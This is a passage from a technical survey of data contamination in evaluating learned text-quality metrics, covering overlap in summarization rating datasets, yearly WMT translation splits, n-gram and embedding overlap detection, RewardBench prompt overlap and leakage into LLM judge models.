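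Wu and colleagues also trained the metric on one collection and tested it on the other, which separates the data more thoroughly. On Newsroom, the Spearman correlation with ratings of coherence fell only from 0.639 to 0.627. On CNN/DailyMail, the correlation for overall quality fell from 0.334 to 0.287. Since they had already removed the shared references, the drops probably reflect differences between the two kinds of news text.

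Removing duplicates is a weaker precaution, because two different summaries of one article are not duplicates and both remain. Chan, Zeng and Ji (2023), in *Interpretable Automatic Fine-grained Inconsistency Detection in Text Summarization*, trained a model to recognise types of factual error in summaries. They took a dataset that other researchers had merged from four rated collections, removed duplicate article-summary pairs, and randomly divided the remaining 4,489 pairs into 3,689 for training, 300 for validation and 500 for testing. The paper does not mention keeping summaries of the same article together.

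The number of articles on both sides of the split depends on how many summaries each article has. The training set contains 82% of the pairs. If a test summary's article has one other summary, there is an 82% chance that the other summary is in the training set. With four others, the chance that at least one is in the training set rises to 99.9%. Rating collections usually include several summaries per article, so articles very probably appear on both sides of this split.

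The overlap may have affected the comparison between models less than their scores, because Chan and colleagues trained the competing models on the same data. But their model led a plain BERT classifier by only 1.3 F1 points (46.4 against 45.1), and a model that memorises articles more easily could gain that much from the overlap. Repeating the comparison with whole articles held out would show whether the lead depends on it.

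### The yearly cycle of translation metrics

Translation researchers can get new test data each year from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which holds one contest for translation systems and another for metrics that score those systems' output. The texts and many of the systems are new each time.

WMT (2026) released the source texts and translations on 23 July 2026 and closed submissions on 2 August. Nobody could train a metric on the human ratings, because they did not exist yet and were not due until about September. Participants could upload their scores up to ten times and see a result immediately, but this result measured agreement with simple automatic metrics, so it could not reveal the human ratings.

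Once the contest is over, the ratings become training data for the next one. WMT (2025) recommended the 2024 test set for choosing settings, and in 2026 the organisers offered the 2025 ratings for training. Their list for that year goes back to 2008:

| Test data from | Rating method |
|---|---|
| 2008–2015 | Raters rank several translations of a sentence |
| 2016–2022 | Direct assessment (DA): one score from 0 to 100 |
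| 2020–2024 | MQM: professional translators mark errors, and each error costs points according to its severity |
| 2025 | ESA: raters mark errors and then give a score from 0 to 100 |

Researchers outside the contest copy the arrangement. *Remedy* (2025) calls it standard practice to train on earlier years, validate on previous ones and test on the current one. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) uses 2020 to 2022 for training and 2023 and 2024 for meta-evaluation, explicitly to avoid leakage. These tests offer weaker protection than the contest because the ratings are already public. Researchers have to refrain from using them, and they can try many versions of a metric on the same test.

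In *Dynamic Meta-Metrics*, Zhang, Vasselli and colleagues (2026) split their data by year to train and test a metric that combines the scores of existing metrics. They trained and validated it on data from 2021 to 2024 and tested it on data from 2025, for translations from English into Czech, Chinese, Japanese and Ukrainian. Within each of the earlier years, they used about 80% of the source segments for training and the rest for validation.

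On the 2025 data, a small neural network that combined the scores reached 0.787 on a measure of how well a metric orders systems, where 1 is best. A linear regression on the same scores reached only 0.373. Its weights evidently did not carry over from the earlier years, possibly because the 2025 segments contained several sentences each, while segments from earlier years were single sentences.

Some of the combined metrics, including BLEURT-20 and MetricX-24, were trained on earlier WMT ratings. They may have looked more accurate on part of the training data than they are on new text, and the combination would then give them too much weight. This leak would lower the 2025 result, not raise it, because those metrics are older than the 2025 data.

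### One sentence, several dates

A yearly split works only if each sentence belongs to one year. Zhang and colleagues added the year to every identifier so that items from different years could not be confused. This does not detect repeated text, so a sentence that occurred in two years would count as two items. They used one official set of ratings for each year, so repeated annotation should not have caused such cases in their data.

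Researchers often have old translations rated again, so a developer who splits ratings by annotation date could train on one set of labels for a translation and test on another set for the same translation. Garland and Berger (*Pterodactyl*, 2026) trained their entry in the 2026 contest on English–German translations from the 2023 test, with ESA ratings that other researchers had added in 2024. For *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), professional translators revised earlier error annotations for 100 English–German and 247 Chinese–English source segments from the 2023 data.

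Splitting the data by rating method does not prevent contamination either. According to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), DA ratings exist for 2015 to 2023 and MQM ratings from 2020 onwards. Because these periods overlap, a metric trained on all the DA ratings and tested on all the MQM ratings could be tested on translations it was trained on.

A split by date should use the year of the test set the text comes from, not the year the ratings appeared. *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* (2023) uses training and test ratings that both appeared in 2021, but the split is sound because the training ratings cover translations from the 2020 contest and the test ratings cover translations from 2021. Comparing the source texts directly is a useful further check, since a text can accidentally reappear in a later test set.

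### What a yearly split does not guarantee

A test set of new texts can still contain systems from the training data, because teams and commercial services often enter updated versions of the same system several years running. A metric can then benefit from having learned a system's style. Some of the raters may also be the same. Anyone making a claim about unfamiliar systems has to remove the returning ones from the test, or at least report their results separately.

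If the rating method changes between training and testing, a metric may do badly for reasons unrelated to overfitting. Zhang and colleagues trained on ratings from four years, each with its own rating rules, and rescaled the scores within each year and language pair. In 2026, WMT switched to a version of ESA in which raters see three translations at once.

Garland and Berger had no earlier ratings of this kind. One of their tasks was to separate translations with errors from those without by applying a cut-off to their language model's score. They preferred a prompt that worked about equally well over a range of cut-offs to one that did slightly better at a single cut-off, because the best cut-off for the new ratings might differ.

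Translation systems also improve over time, so a metric trained on old ratings has to judge better translations than those it learned from. Sellam and colleagues simulated this with data from 2017. They sorted the translations into ten equal bins by rating, drew the training data mostly from the low bins and the test data mostly from the high ones, and increased the imbalance in steps. BLEURT without its pre-training on artificial sentence pairs soon fell below BERTScore, and then below sentence-level BLEU. With that pre-training, it fell below them only in the most extreme setting, which left 11.9% of the training records.

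In the same experiment, all the metrics correlated less with the human ratings as the test translations got better, including BLEU, which has no training stage. Good translations differ less in quality, so they are harder to rank. A drop in correlation from one year to the next therefore does not by itself show that the earlier result was contaminated.

Test data from a new year may also be the same kind of text as the training data. If both are mostly news, the result is little evidence of how well the metric works on medical or legal translation. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* trains metrics on WMT ratings and finds that they lose accuracy on biomedical texts. To claim that a metric works on a new subject, a developer has to hold out a subject as well as a year.

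A yearly split separates the ratings but does not control which texts the language model inside a metric was trained on. *Data Portraits* (2023) compares the non-English reference translations in WMT test sets with the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. Most of the documents with high overlap came from older test sets, which had been online for years, but the Pile also contained a complete document from the 2020 English–Inuktitut test set.

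## Finding overlap between training data and test sets

A sound split within one rating dataset does not prevent contamination when a developer trains on that dataset and tests on another, or merges several to get more training data. Many of these datasets were published separately, but a large share of them cover summaries of articles from the same two benchmarks, CNN/DailyMail and XSum.

### Rating datasets that share articles

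Several collections contain human judgments of factual errors in summaries. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) presents FRANK, for which three crowd workers judged each sentence of 2,250 summaries. Five systems wrote the CNN/DailyMail summaries, and four wrote the XSum summaries. QAGS and XSum-Faith, both from 2020, contain similar judgments.

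| Rating dataset | Source benchmark | Split | What people marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | CNN/DailyMail | Test (100 articles) | Four qualities, each from 1 to 5 |
| RoSE | CNN/DailyMail | Validation (1,000) and test (500) | Facts from the reference |
| RoSE | XSum | Test (500) | Facts from the reference |
| FRANK | CNN/DailyMail | Probably test (250) | Type of error in each sentence |
| FRANK | XSum | Probably test (250) | Type of error in each sentence |
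| QAGS | CNN/DailyMail and XSum | Probably test | Whether each sentence is consistent with the article |
| XSum-Faith | XSum | Probably test | Unsupported passages |

FRANK's articles probably come from the test split, because FRANK uses published system outputs and researchers usually publish outputs for that split. A developer can find out for certain by looking up each article in the benchmark's own split files.

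Even random sampling makes some overlap likely. If SummEval's 100 articles and FRANK's 250 are independent random samples of CNN/DailyMail's 11,490 test articles, the expected number of shared articles is 100 × 250 / 11,490 ≈ 2.2, and the chance of at least one is about 89%. The same calculation for FRANK and RoSE, which has 500 test articles, gives 10.9 expected shared articles. Some systems, such as BART, also appear in more than one collection, so collections that share an article can also share an identical summary of it.

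Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, found the same summaries in more than one dataset when they merged nine rating datasets, including SummEval, FRANK, QAGS and XSum-Faith, into a benchmark called AggreFact. They converted every rating to a yes-or-no label for factual consistency and removed duplicates, leaving 9,319 distinct summaries. One hundred summaries had conflicting labels in two datasets, 98 in FRANK and XSum-Faith and two in FRANK and SummEval. They corrected these labels using their own judgment.

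FRANK has four summaries per XSum article, so the 98 conflicts involve at least 25 articles, a tenth of FRANK's XSum articles. The full overlap is probably larger, because this count excludes identical summaries whose labels agree. A metric trained on XSum-Faith and tested on FRANK would score higher by memorizing the summaries whose labels agree, but would lose points on the 98 conflicts. A modest test score therefore does not prove that two collections are separate.

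Merging also creates a new shortcut, because a metric can score well by recognizing which dataset a summary came from. Pagnoni and colleagues found factual errors in 92% of the XSum summaries and 43% of the CNN/DailyMail ones. A metric that labeled every XSum summary as containing errors and every CNN/DailyMail summary as error-free would be correct about 73% of the time on FRANK. Tang and colleagues report results for XSum and CNN/DailyMail separately, which removes this advantage.

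AggreFact splits three of its nine datasets, including QAGS, into validation and test data by odd and even index numbers. If a dataset lists an article's summaries one after another, this puts nearly every article in both the validation and test data. The overlap does little harm in AggreFact because the validation data are used only to choose the cut-off score between consistent and inconsistent summaries. Anyone training a metric on the validation data would first need to regroup the records by article.

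DAE, the faithfulness metric that turned out to favour copied text, had been trained on XSum-Faith, so Tang and colleagues also dropped its scores for older systems' summaries of XSum articles. They kept its score for newer systems' summaries, which was the highest of any metric. The newer systems may have summarised some of the same articles, and only comparing the articles would show whether overlap contributed to DAE's lead.

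### From identifiers to word sequences

Comparing article identifiers is the easiest check. If two datasets keep the benchmark's original identifiers, matching the two lists reveals every shared article, even when the summaries have nothing in common. This check fails if someone has renumbered the records in a repackaged copy, and it misses a story that two benchmarks include under different identifiers.

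Exact text matching finds copies of the same text that have different ID numbers. The developer converts each text to lower case, strips punctuation and extra spaces, and looks for identical results. This method misses copies that differ by even one corrected typo or a missing last paragraph. Articles, references and rated summaries need to be compared separately, because records with the same article belong in the same group when the data is split, and records with the same summary may also share a rating.

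Searching for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, can find copied text even after small edits. A long run rarely occurs in two unrelated texts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes this method and a variant that looks for identical stretches of, for example, 50 characters. Using 8-grams, the developers of the Tülu 3 chatbot found test questions in several popular training datasets, such as NuminaMath, which overlapped with the mathematics test MATH.

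There are several ways to turn matches into a score. Let G(t) be the set of n-grams in a training text t, and G(q) the set in a test question q. NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) uses the share of the question's n-grams that occur in the training text, for n = 8 and n = 13:

$$\frac{|G(t)\cap G(q)|}{|G(q)|}$$

*CHIMERA* (2026), which presents a set of artificial reasoning questions for training, divides by the n-grams in either text instead:

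$$\frac{|G(t)\cap G(q)|}{|G(t)\cup G(q)|}$$

Suppose a 1,000-word training text contains a 100-word test question verbatim. If no 8-grams repeat, the question has 93 and the training text has 993. Dividing the 93 shared 8-grams by the number in the question gives a score of 1, but dividing by the number in the training text gives 93/993 ≈ 0.09. *CHIMERA* then averages each training question's highest score over all the training questions, which further reduces the effect of a match. One exact copy among 10,000 otherwise unrelated questions would give an average of 0.0001. The number of matched test items and a list of the closest pairs are more useful than an average.

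*CHIMERA* reports 8-gram overlap scores of 0 for GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 7.89 × 10⁻⁶ for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The 13-gram scores are 0 for both. The paper concludes that contamination is unlikely to explain the gains from training on its questions. These scores make long verbatim copies very unlikely, but they don't detect reworded questions.

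N-gram matching is particularly weak on short texts. One exercise in MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems, reads "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure". It has ten words, so it contains three 8-grams and no 13-grams. "Write Python code that turns a list of lists into one flat list" describes the same task but shares none of those 8-grams. News articles can produce false matches, because two unrelated reports may quote the same long official statement.

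### Comparing meaning

An embedding model can find rewordings. It turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Texts can also get a high score because they share a topic or style, so a person or a language model has to examine the closest pairs. NVIDIA combined all these steps when it checked the data for its Nemotron 3.5 models against 30 benchmarks. The models are chatbots and agents, not metrics, but the procedure carries over:

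1. Reduce each training sample to its prompt and strip boilerplate that recurs throughout a dataset.
2. Calculate the n-gram overlap with every benchmark question. Also cut both texts into overlapping windows of 512 bytes (roughly 85 English words), embed them with a small model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, and keep the highest cosine for any pair of windows.
3. For each question, select the 20 samples with the highest combined score and the top two on each measure. Discard pairs with a cosine below 0.75 and an n-gram overlap below 0.5.
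4. Give the remaining pairs to a judge, Claude Opus 4.6, which decides whether the sample is a copy, a paraphrase, a leak of the answer or method, or harmless, and rates the severity from 0 to 4.
5. Remove the sample if the judge finds contamination with a severity of at least 3.

To test the procedure, NVIDIA altered questions from two benchmarks in 13 ways and mixed the resulting 14,063 texts with 12,763 unrelated questions from similar fields. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, n-gram overlap alone found 26.3% of the altered questions, embeddings alone found 61.2% and the judge found 87.5%. On GPQA Diamond, the judge found 79.1%. It wrongly flagged one unrelated question. The next table shows the share of altered questions that at least one of the three methods found.

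| Change to the question | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact copy) | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Hidden among other questions | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Paraphrased | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translated | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| Cut down to the beginning | 90.2% | 68.8% |
| Made more general | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| Words deleted | 67.1% | 55.3% |

Some of the misses hardly count, because the heaviest changes left too little of the question to identify it.

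In the real training data, the procedure removed 20,671 samples. These were only about 0.09% of the data, but they matched 6.0% of all the benchmark questions and a quarter of the problems in MATH-500. Some were Chinese translations of these problems that asked for a different quantity, such as the sum of the numerator and denominator of the original answer.

A metric developer would have to change NVIDIA's procedure in two ways. It compares only prompts, so it would miss two records that share a rated summary but have different text around it. The developer would also have to ask the judge whether two texts are versions of the same article. CNN and Daily Mail reports of the same football match are a borderline case. They are separate articles, but a metric can learn the result from one and use it to judge summaries of the other. Keeping them on the same side of a split has little downside.

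### Test items that recur in other words

The fewer candidates a judge examines, the more matches it can miss. In *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its data. They embedded all the fine-tuning data and 1% of the earlier training data, then had a language model examine the texts closest to each test item. Among the 100 closest texts, they found at least one with equivalent content for every MBPP exercise and for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. When they checked only the closest text, they found a match for 28.4% of the CodeForces problems. NVIDIA's procedure may also miss matches, because it examines at most 24 candidates per question.

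Many of these equivalents probably arose independently, since flattening a nested list is a standard exercise. Whether practising it should count as contamination is debatable, but it affects what a test result means. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark's items, either verbatim or reworded, and tested it on both halves. On MBPP, training on verbatim items raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the half used for training and by 2 on the other half. Training on reworded items raised it by 9 points on the training half and 7 on the other. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, both kinds of training added about 20 points on both halves. Training on reworded items brought almost no gain on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles.

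The model improved on the unused half because it had learned how to handle items of that kind; it could not have remembered those items. The skill mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks. Removing duplicates does not prevent this problem. A learned metric with the same problem would have high accuracy on new CNN/DailyMail articles but lower accuracy on other texts.

### Shared prompts in RewardBench

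Reward models are learned metrics for chatbot answers, and overlap is well documented in one of their main benchmarks, *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024). It contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and a reward model passes an item if it scores the better answer higher. Many of the prompts came from public test sets, such as AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, which test chatbots, and LLMBar, which tests language models as judges.

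The models in *Skywork-Reward* led RewardBench in October 2024. They were trained on 81,973 pairs of answers, 27,785 of which came from a dataset called Magpie Ultra. Researchers made that dataset by giving the language model Llama 3.1 405B only the marker that opens a user's turn, after which the model generated a user's question. The RewardBench team noticed that many of these questions resembled the benchmark's prompts, and suspected that Llama had been trained on those prompts and was reproducing them.

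The Skywork developers then ran the team's matching script, which looks for shared sequences of 7 to 13 words, on their own data and on two other popular datasets. They removed the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra and ran the script again.

| Training dataset | Matching training prompts | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork, original | 5,402 | 673 |
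| Skywork, cleaned | 445 | 460 |

Cleaning removed 92% of the matching training prompts, but the number of RewardBench prompts with a match fell by only 32%. Many training prompts had evidently matched the same few test prompts, and the developers had cleaned only part of the dataset. Counting only the matching training prompts therefore overstates how much the cleaning reduced overlap with the test set.

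They retrained both models on the cleaned data, and the average scores went up.

| Model and data | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 |
| 8B, cleaned | 93.1 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 96.7 |
| 27B, original | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| 27B, cleaned | 94.3 | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |

Removing every matching pair, in all parts of the dataset, gave almost the same results.

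The result is less surprising given that the training data shared prompts with the benchmark but has not been shown to share answers or labels. Llama wrote the answers in Magpie Ultra, and another reward model, ArmoRM, chose the better one for each prompt. RewardBench pairs the same prompts with different answers. Anything a reward model has memorized about a prompt alone also adds equally to both answers' scores and cancels out when they are compared, as memorized article averages do in a within-article correlation. In the overlapping caption datasets, by contrast, the duplicates had nearly identical human scores, and the overlap raised accuracy.

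*Skywork-Reward* suggests that the score may have increased because many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflict with RewardBench's. If ArmoRM tended to choose a kind of answer that RewardBench labels as worse, training on those choices would lower the score. The developers saw no obvious difference between the matching prompts and the rest, but such a conflict would show in the answers, and they left a close study of those to later work.

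Chance may explain much of the change. The 27B model lost 1.5 points in Chat Hard, which is about seven of 456 items. On RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark made mostly from unpublished prompts, Malik and colleagues measured 75.8 for the original 27B model and 75.3 for the cleaned one, so the improvement did not appear there. Safety scores rose in all three comparisons, possibly because removing Magpie Ultra pairs made safety data a larger share of the training data.

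A better experiment would compare the cleaned dataset with one missing the same number of non-matching Magpie Ultra pairs. It would also report accuracy separately for the 673 matched test prompts and the rest. Without these comparisons, the case shows that overlapping prompts do not always raise a score, but not that they had no effect.

### How RewardBench 2 chose its prompts

Malik and colleagues wanted the prompts in RewardBench 2 to be independent of the tests that developers later run on chatbots. For four of the benchmark's six parts, they took prompts from unreleased conversations in WildChat, a collection of chats that users had agreed to share. They used classifiers to assess the prompts' quality and topic, inspected them by hand, and reduced about 3,000 candidates from all sources to 1,865.

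Of the other two parts, the 450 safety prompts (24% of the total) draw on an existing dataset called CoCoNot, and the team wrote the remaining 102 prompts with help from AI models. The check against twenty chatbot tests covered all the prompts, but it did not cover overlap with the data used to train reward models.

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. Most items now have four answers instead of two, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%, and Malik and colleagues deliberately chose harder tasks, so the drop does not measure contamination in the original. Among 17 reward models they trained, scores on the two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.97, so the old prompts had apparently not distorted the ranking of those models much.

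RM-Bench, ReWordBench and M-RewardBench reuse prompts from RewardBench, with changes of style, wording or language, so a reward model trained on RewardBench prompts is also contaminated for these three benchmarks. N-gram matching would miss the translated prompts in M-RewardBench.

New prompts also stop being new once somebody develops a metric on them. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses 100 items from each of five parts of RewardBench 2 to develop written instructions for judge models, and tests the instructions on the other 1,263 items in those parts. That split is proper for the paper's own test, but anyone who adopts the instructions and tests a judge on RewardBench 2 has to leave out the same 500 items, which requires a list of their identifiers.

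## When the metric is a large language model

The checks described so far depend on being able to search the metric's training data. That is rarely possible for a judge model, because most developers of large language models do not publish the texts they train on. Downloadable weights don't solve this. Cong and colleagues ran all 17 of their judge models from such weights, but the weights do not show which texts went into them. Contamination can reach a judge model in four ways, which differ in who is able to notice it:

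| Exposure | What reaches the judge model | Who can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Public files of ratings collected from the web | Usually only the model's developer |
| Prompt tuning | The wording, scale or cut-off that worked best on the test ratings | Whoever chose the prompt |
| Worked examples | Rated texts from the test set, placed in the prompt | Anyone who can read the prompt |
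| Machine-made labels | Another model's judgments, used for fine-tuning | The metric's developers, and others if the developers name the labelling model |

### Public ratings in the pretraining data

SummEval has been public since 2020. The copy that Haldar and colleagues used has the articles, summaries and ratings in one file, so a developer who collected it for pretraining also collected the ratings that judge models are tested against. Apparently no published study has measured whether judge models have memorised these ratings, or those of any similar dataset.

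The nearest recent attempt to detect contamination concerns exam questions. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) used 37 public datasets, including SummEval, to test Jev, a commercial model that returns a score or a choice instead of text. They write that they cannot rule out contamination, because the training data are not public. They searched for memorisation mainly in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, where Jev did better on questions that need calculation than on the rest. Their probes ruled out shallow memorisation but not memorised pairs of questions and answers.

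Memorised ratings are also hard to recognise from a judge model's scores. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-3.5-Turbo rate SummEval's summaries with and without the articles. Without the articles, its Kendall correlation with the experts' relevance scores fell from 0.330 to 0.183. Nobody can tell whether a summary keeps what matters without knowing the article, so the remaining agreement must have another source. Stureborg and colleagues suspect features of the summaries that happen to accompany high ratings, but memory of the articles or the ratings would produce the same result. New ratings of the same summaries could help separate these explanations, because a model that had memorised the published ratings should agree with them better than with equally reliable new ones.

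A judge model's scores may also shift if its training data included only the articles. Stureborg and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. For summaries that GPT-4 rated 2 for coherence, the source articles had an average perplexity of 8.32, and for those it rated 5, the average was 6.51. For the human experts' ratings, the two averages were nearly equal, at 7.67 and 7.63. Training on an article makes it easier to predict, so a judge model could give higher scores to summaries of articles it was trained on. But simple writing is also easy to predict, so the comparison doesn't prove that GPT-4 was trained on these articles.

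Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, classify contamination by which precautions fail to prevent it. They argue that keeping a test set private prevents only direct exposure to its items. A model can still have read the source documents, learned how an event turned out, or trained on many items that follow the same pattern. It can also find the answers during the test; for example, a judge model with web access could look up SummEval's scores. Angulo and colleagues propose reporting the contamination status with each score and allow "unknown" as an entry. The status of most judge models tested on SummEval is unknown.

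### New articles and a short-lived advantage

One way to rule out exposure in pretraining is to test on texts and ratings that did not exist when the developer trained the model. The organisers of a 2023 contest for metrics did this, as Leiter, Opitz and colleagues (2023), in *Eval4NLP 2023 Shared Task on Prompting Large Language Models as Explainable Metrics*, describe:

1. Participants could use only six listed language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and could not fine-tune them. They competed on prompts, on ways of extracting a score and on combinations of models.
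2. For development, they received SummEval, divided into 320 summaries for training and 1,280 for development. The organisers averaged its four scores into one.
3. For the test, the organisers took sections of English Wikipedia pages created after 15 July 2023, a few days before the release of Llama 2, on which several of the listed models were built. Five systems summarised the sections.
4. Two annotators marked relevant facts, unsupported content and language errors. The final test used 671 summaries, with the ratings of the more consistent annotator.

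| Metric | Kendall correlation on the test |
|---|---|
| Team DSBA, 13-billion-parameter model | 0.633 |
| Team iML, small model | 0.615 |
| 70-billion-parameter model with a standard prompt | 0.600 |
| BERTScore | 0.578 |

The two annotators' scores correlated at 0.625 on the 373 summaries both rated, so the best entry agreed with the main annotator about as well as the second annotator did. DSBA and iML had also led on SummEval, where both reported 0.45 and the organisers' best baseline reached 0.44. Their prompts therefore worked on texts quite unlike the news stories used to develop them.

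A new page can still contain old information. Leiter and colleagues warn that some of the text may have been copied, translated from other languages or generated by a computer. One page is about a merchant who traded between North Carolina and the West Indies in the 1720s, and a model's training data may include other text about him. The date also helps prevent contamination only for models trained before it. This test is no safer than SummEval for models trained since, because the organisers released parts of the dataset and the training data may include both the pages and the ratings.

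Stureborg and colleagues made a weaker argument from dates. They developed their settings on SummEval and tested them with GPT-4-Turbo on RoSE. They considered RoSE's labels very unlikely to be in OpenAI's training data because of when the dataset was released. This argument no longer holds once developers train on text collected after the release. It was already doubtful for GPT-4-Turbo, because RoSE dates from 2022 and OpenAI gave April 2023 as the first version's knowledge cutoff. A researcher who reuses the argument has to compare the dataset's release date with the cutoff of the exact model version, and check again whenever the model changes.

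### Prompts tuned on the test ratings

A judge model that has never been given human ratings can still be contaminated through its prompt. Anyone who tries several prompts and reports the best result on the same data has fitted the metric to the test. The choice of rating scale can change the result. On SummEval, Stureborg and colleagues got an average Kendall correlation of 0.339 from GPT-4 with a scale of 1 to 5, 0.428 with 1 to 10 and 0.383 with 1 to 100. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), researchers who test judge models on SummEval use different scales and different definitions of fluency, and some give no definition.

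Suppose that several prompts are equally good and that chance shifts each measured correlation by an independent error with standard deviation s. The best-scoring of 20 prompts will then appear better than it is by about 1.87s on average, and the best-scoring of 417 by about 3.0s. If s is 0.01, these overestimates are 0.019 and 0.030. Prompts tested on the same summaries share much of their error, so s should include only the part that differs between them. The figure of 417 comes from Eval4NLP, where one participant made that many of the 1,048 submissions on the development data. The overestimates could not carry over to the test, because the organisers used new ratings for it.

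The test phase allowed ten submissions a day, which left room for tuning on the test itself. In *Which is better?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) describe how the winning DSBA team added two steps after examining the test summaries and their model's scores. Giving the lowest score to summaries that repeated themselves raised the correlation from 0.470 to 0.482, and then merging nearly equal scores raised it to 0.502. The official figure of 0.633 is higher, probably because the organisers later dropped 154 summaries, many of which the annotators had rated before clearing up misunderstandings about the categories. Giving a failed summary a low score is sensible on any data, but merging scores is more suspect because it creates ties, and Kim and colleagues note that Kendall's coefficient may favour ties.

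Tuning probably had little effect in another entry. Mahmoudi (2023), in *Exploring Prompting Large Language Models as Explainable Metrics*, compared six prompts on the test data and submitted the best, which had a correlation of 0.477. The five prompts without worked examples averaged 0.468, so choosing among them could have added only about 0.01.

A prompt borrowed from earlier work may already be tuned to the test ratings. Haldar and colleagues took their prompt format from G-Eval, a judge model whose developers also tested it on SummEval. If those developers adjusted the format to fit SummEval's ratings, anyone who reuses it on SummEval benefits from the adjustment. Haldar and colleagues also took their definitions from SummEval's instructions to its raters, which is harmless because the instructions contain no ratings.

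As with a trained metric, a developer can prevent contamination by choosing the prompt, the scale and any cut-off on 30 of SummEval's articles, then testing them unchanged on the other 70 and reporting the result with the number of variants tried. A second dataset is a stronger test. Stureborg and colleagues chose their settings on SummEval. On RoSE, those settings did significantly better than the best earlier judge model only for CNN/DailyMail, the source the two datasets share, and only at the 90% confidence level.

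### Worked examples from the test set

Many prompts include a few rated texts to show the judge model how to rate. These examples act as training data, so taking one from a test article leaks test data even though the model's weights don't change.

*From Jack of All Trades to Master of One* (Finkelstein, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) uses this effect on purpose. It prompts Gemini 1.5 Pro to mark the errors in a new system's translation of a sentence, using a human rater's marks on other systems' translations of the same sentence as examples. The prompt includes no ratings of the new system. On a measure of how well the marked errors match the human's, this method scored 54% higher than XCOMET, a learned metric, on the 2023 WMT data and 119% higher on the 2024 data. Ratings of three earlier systems were enough to beat XCOMET.

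Like a split by system, this fairly tests only how well the metric judges new systems on the same sentences, and it carries the same risk of a leak into systems. Finkelstein and colleagues also conclude that the metric adapts to the individual rater, so some of the improvement reflects one person's habits. As a control, they use the same number of examples from the same rater but for a different source sentence. Developers can use this control to measure how much of a judge model's accuracy comes from access to ratings for the test item's source sentence.

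The leak can also happen by accident when a program chooses the examples. Two Eval4NLP teams retrieved rated texts that resembled the one to be judged. This is safe if the collection they search shares no articles with the test set; otherwise, the search will tend to pick other summaries of the same article. The contest's split of SummEval may carry this risk. If the organisers shuffled individual summaries, about 96% of the development summaries (1 − 0.8¹⁵) would share an article with at least one of the 320 training summaries.

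### Training on machine-made labels

Developers can have a large language model label the training data and keep all the human ratings for testing.

In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) used five models of different sizes to summarise CNN/DailyMail articles. FLAN-PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, labelled each of the roughly 1.4 million summaries as consistent with its article or not. The researchers trained a model with 11 billion parameters on these labels and on an existing dataset of text pairs labelled for whether one follows from the other. They tested this smaller model on five human-rated collections, including SummEval and FRANK, using ROC-AUC, the probability that a consistent summary scores higher than an inconsistent one.

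| Metric | SummEval | Average of five collections |
|---|---|---|
| Small model without machine-made labels | 80.5 | 82.7 |
| FLAN-PaLM, the labelling model | 83.7 | 84.9 |
| Small model with machine-made labels | 88.5 | 87.8 |

The articles still need a proper split. Each summariser wrote about 277,000 summaries, and CNN/DailyMail's validation and test splits together have fewer than 25,000 articles, so most of the articles must come from the training split. Anyone who repeats the method should check that no test articles are included.

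Artificial training data can also make a metric accurate on one benchmark but not on others, so a test on a single benchmark can miss the problem. Gekhman and colleagues compared their method with Falsesum, which makes false summaries by replacing phrases in reference summaries. They used 100,000 CNN/DailyMail examples for each. On human-rated CNN/DailyMail summaries, the two methods scored 87.9 and 87.8. On XSum summaries, their own method scored 86.0 but Falsesum scored only 75.4, below the 85.0 of the model trained without either.

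Machine-made labels can also train a better metric than human ones when there are many more of them. Oh, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback*, trained one copy of a model with 8 billion parameters on 5,853 human-labelled summaries and another on 102,640 summaries labelled by a larger model. Tested against human labels, the copy trained on human labels had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and on faulty sentences) of 69.8%, and the copy trained on machine-made labels had 73.4%. With a quarter of the machine-made labels, balanced accuracy was still 71.6%, so Oh and colleagues estimate that five machine-made labels are about as useful as one human label. That ratio is rough, since accuracy fell to 69.4% with half of the machine-made labels. The human training and test labels came from the same collections,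 so any articles they shared would have favoured the copy trained on human labels, which still scored lower.

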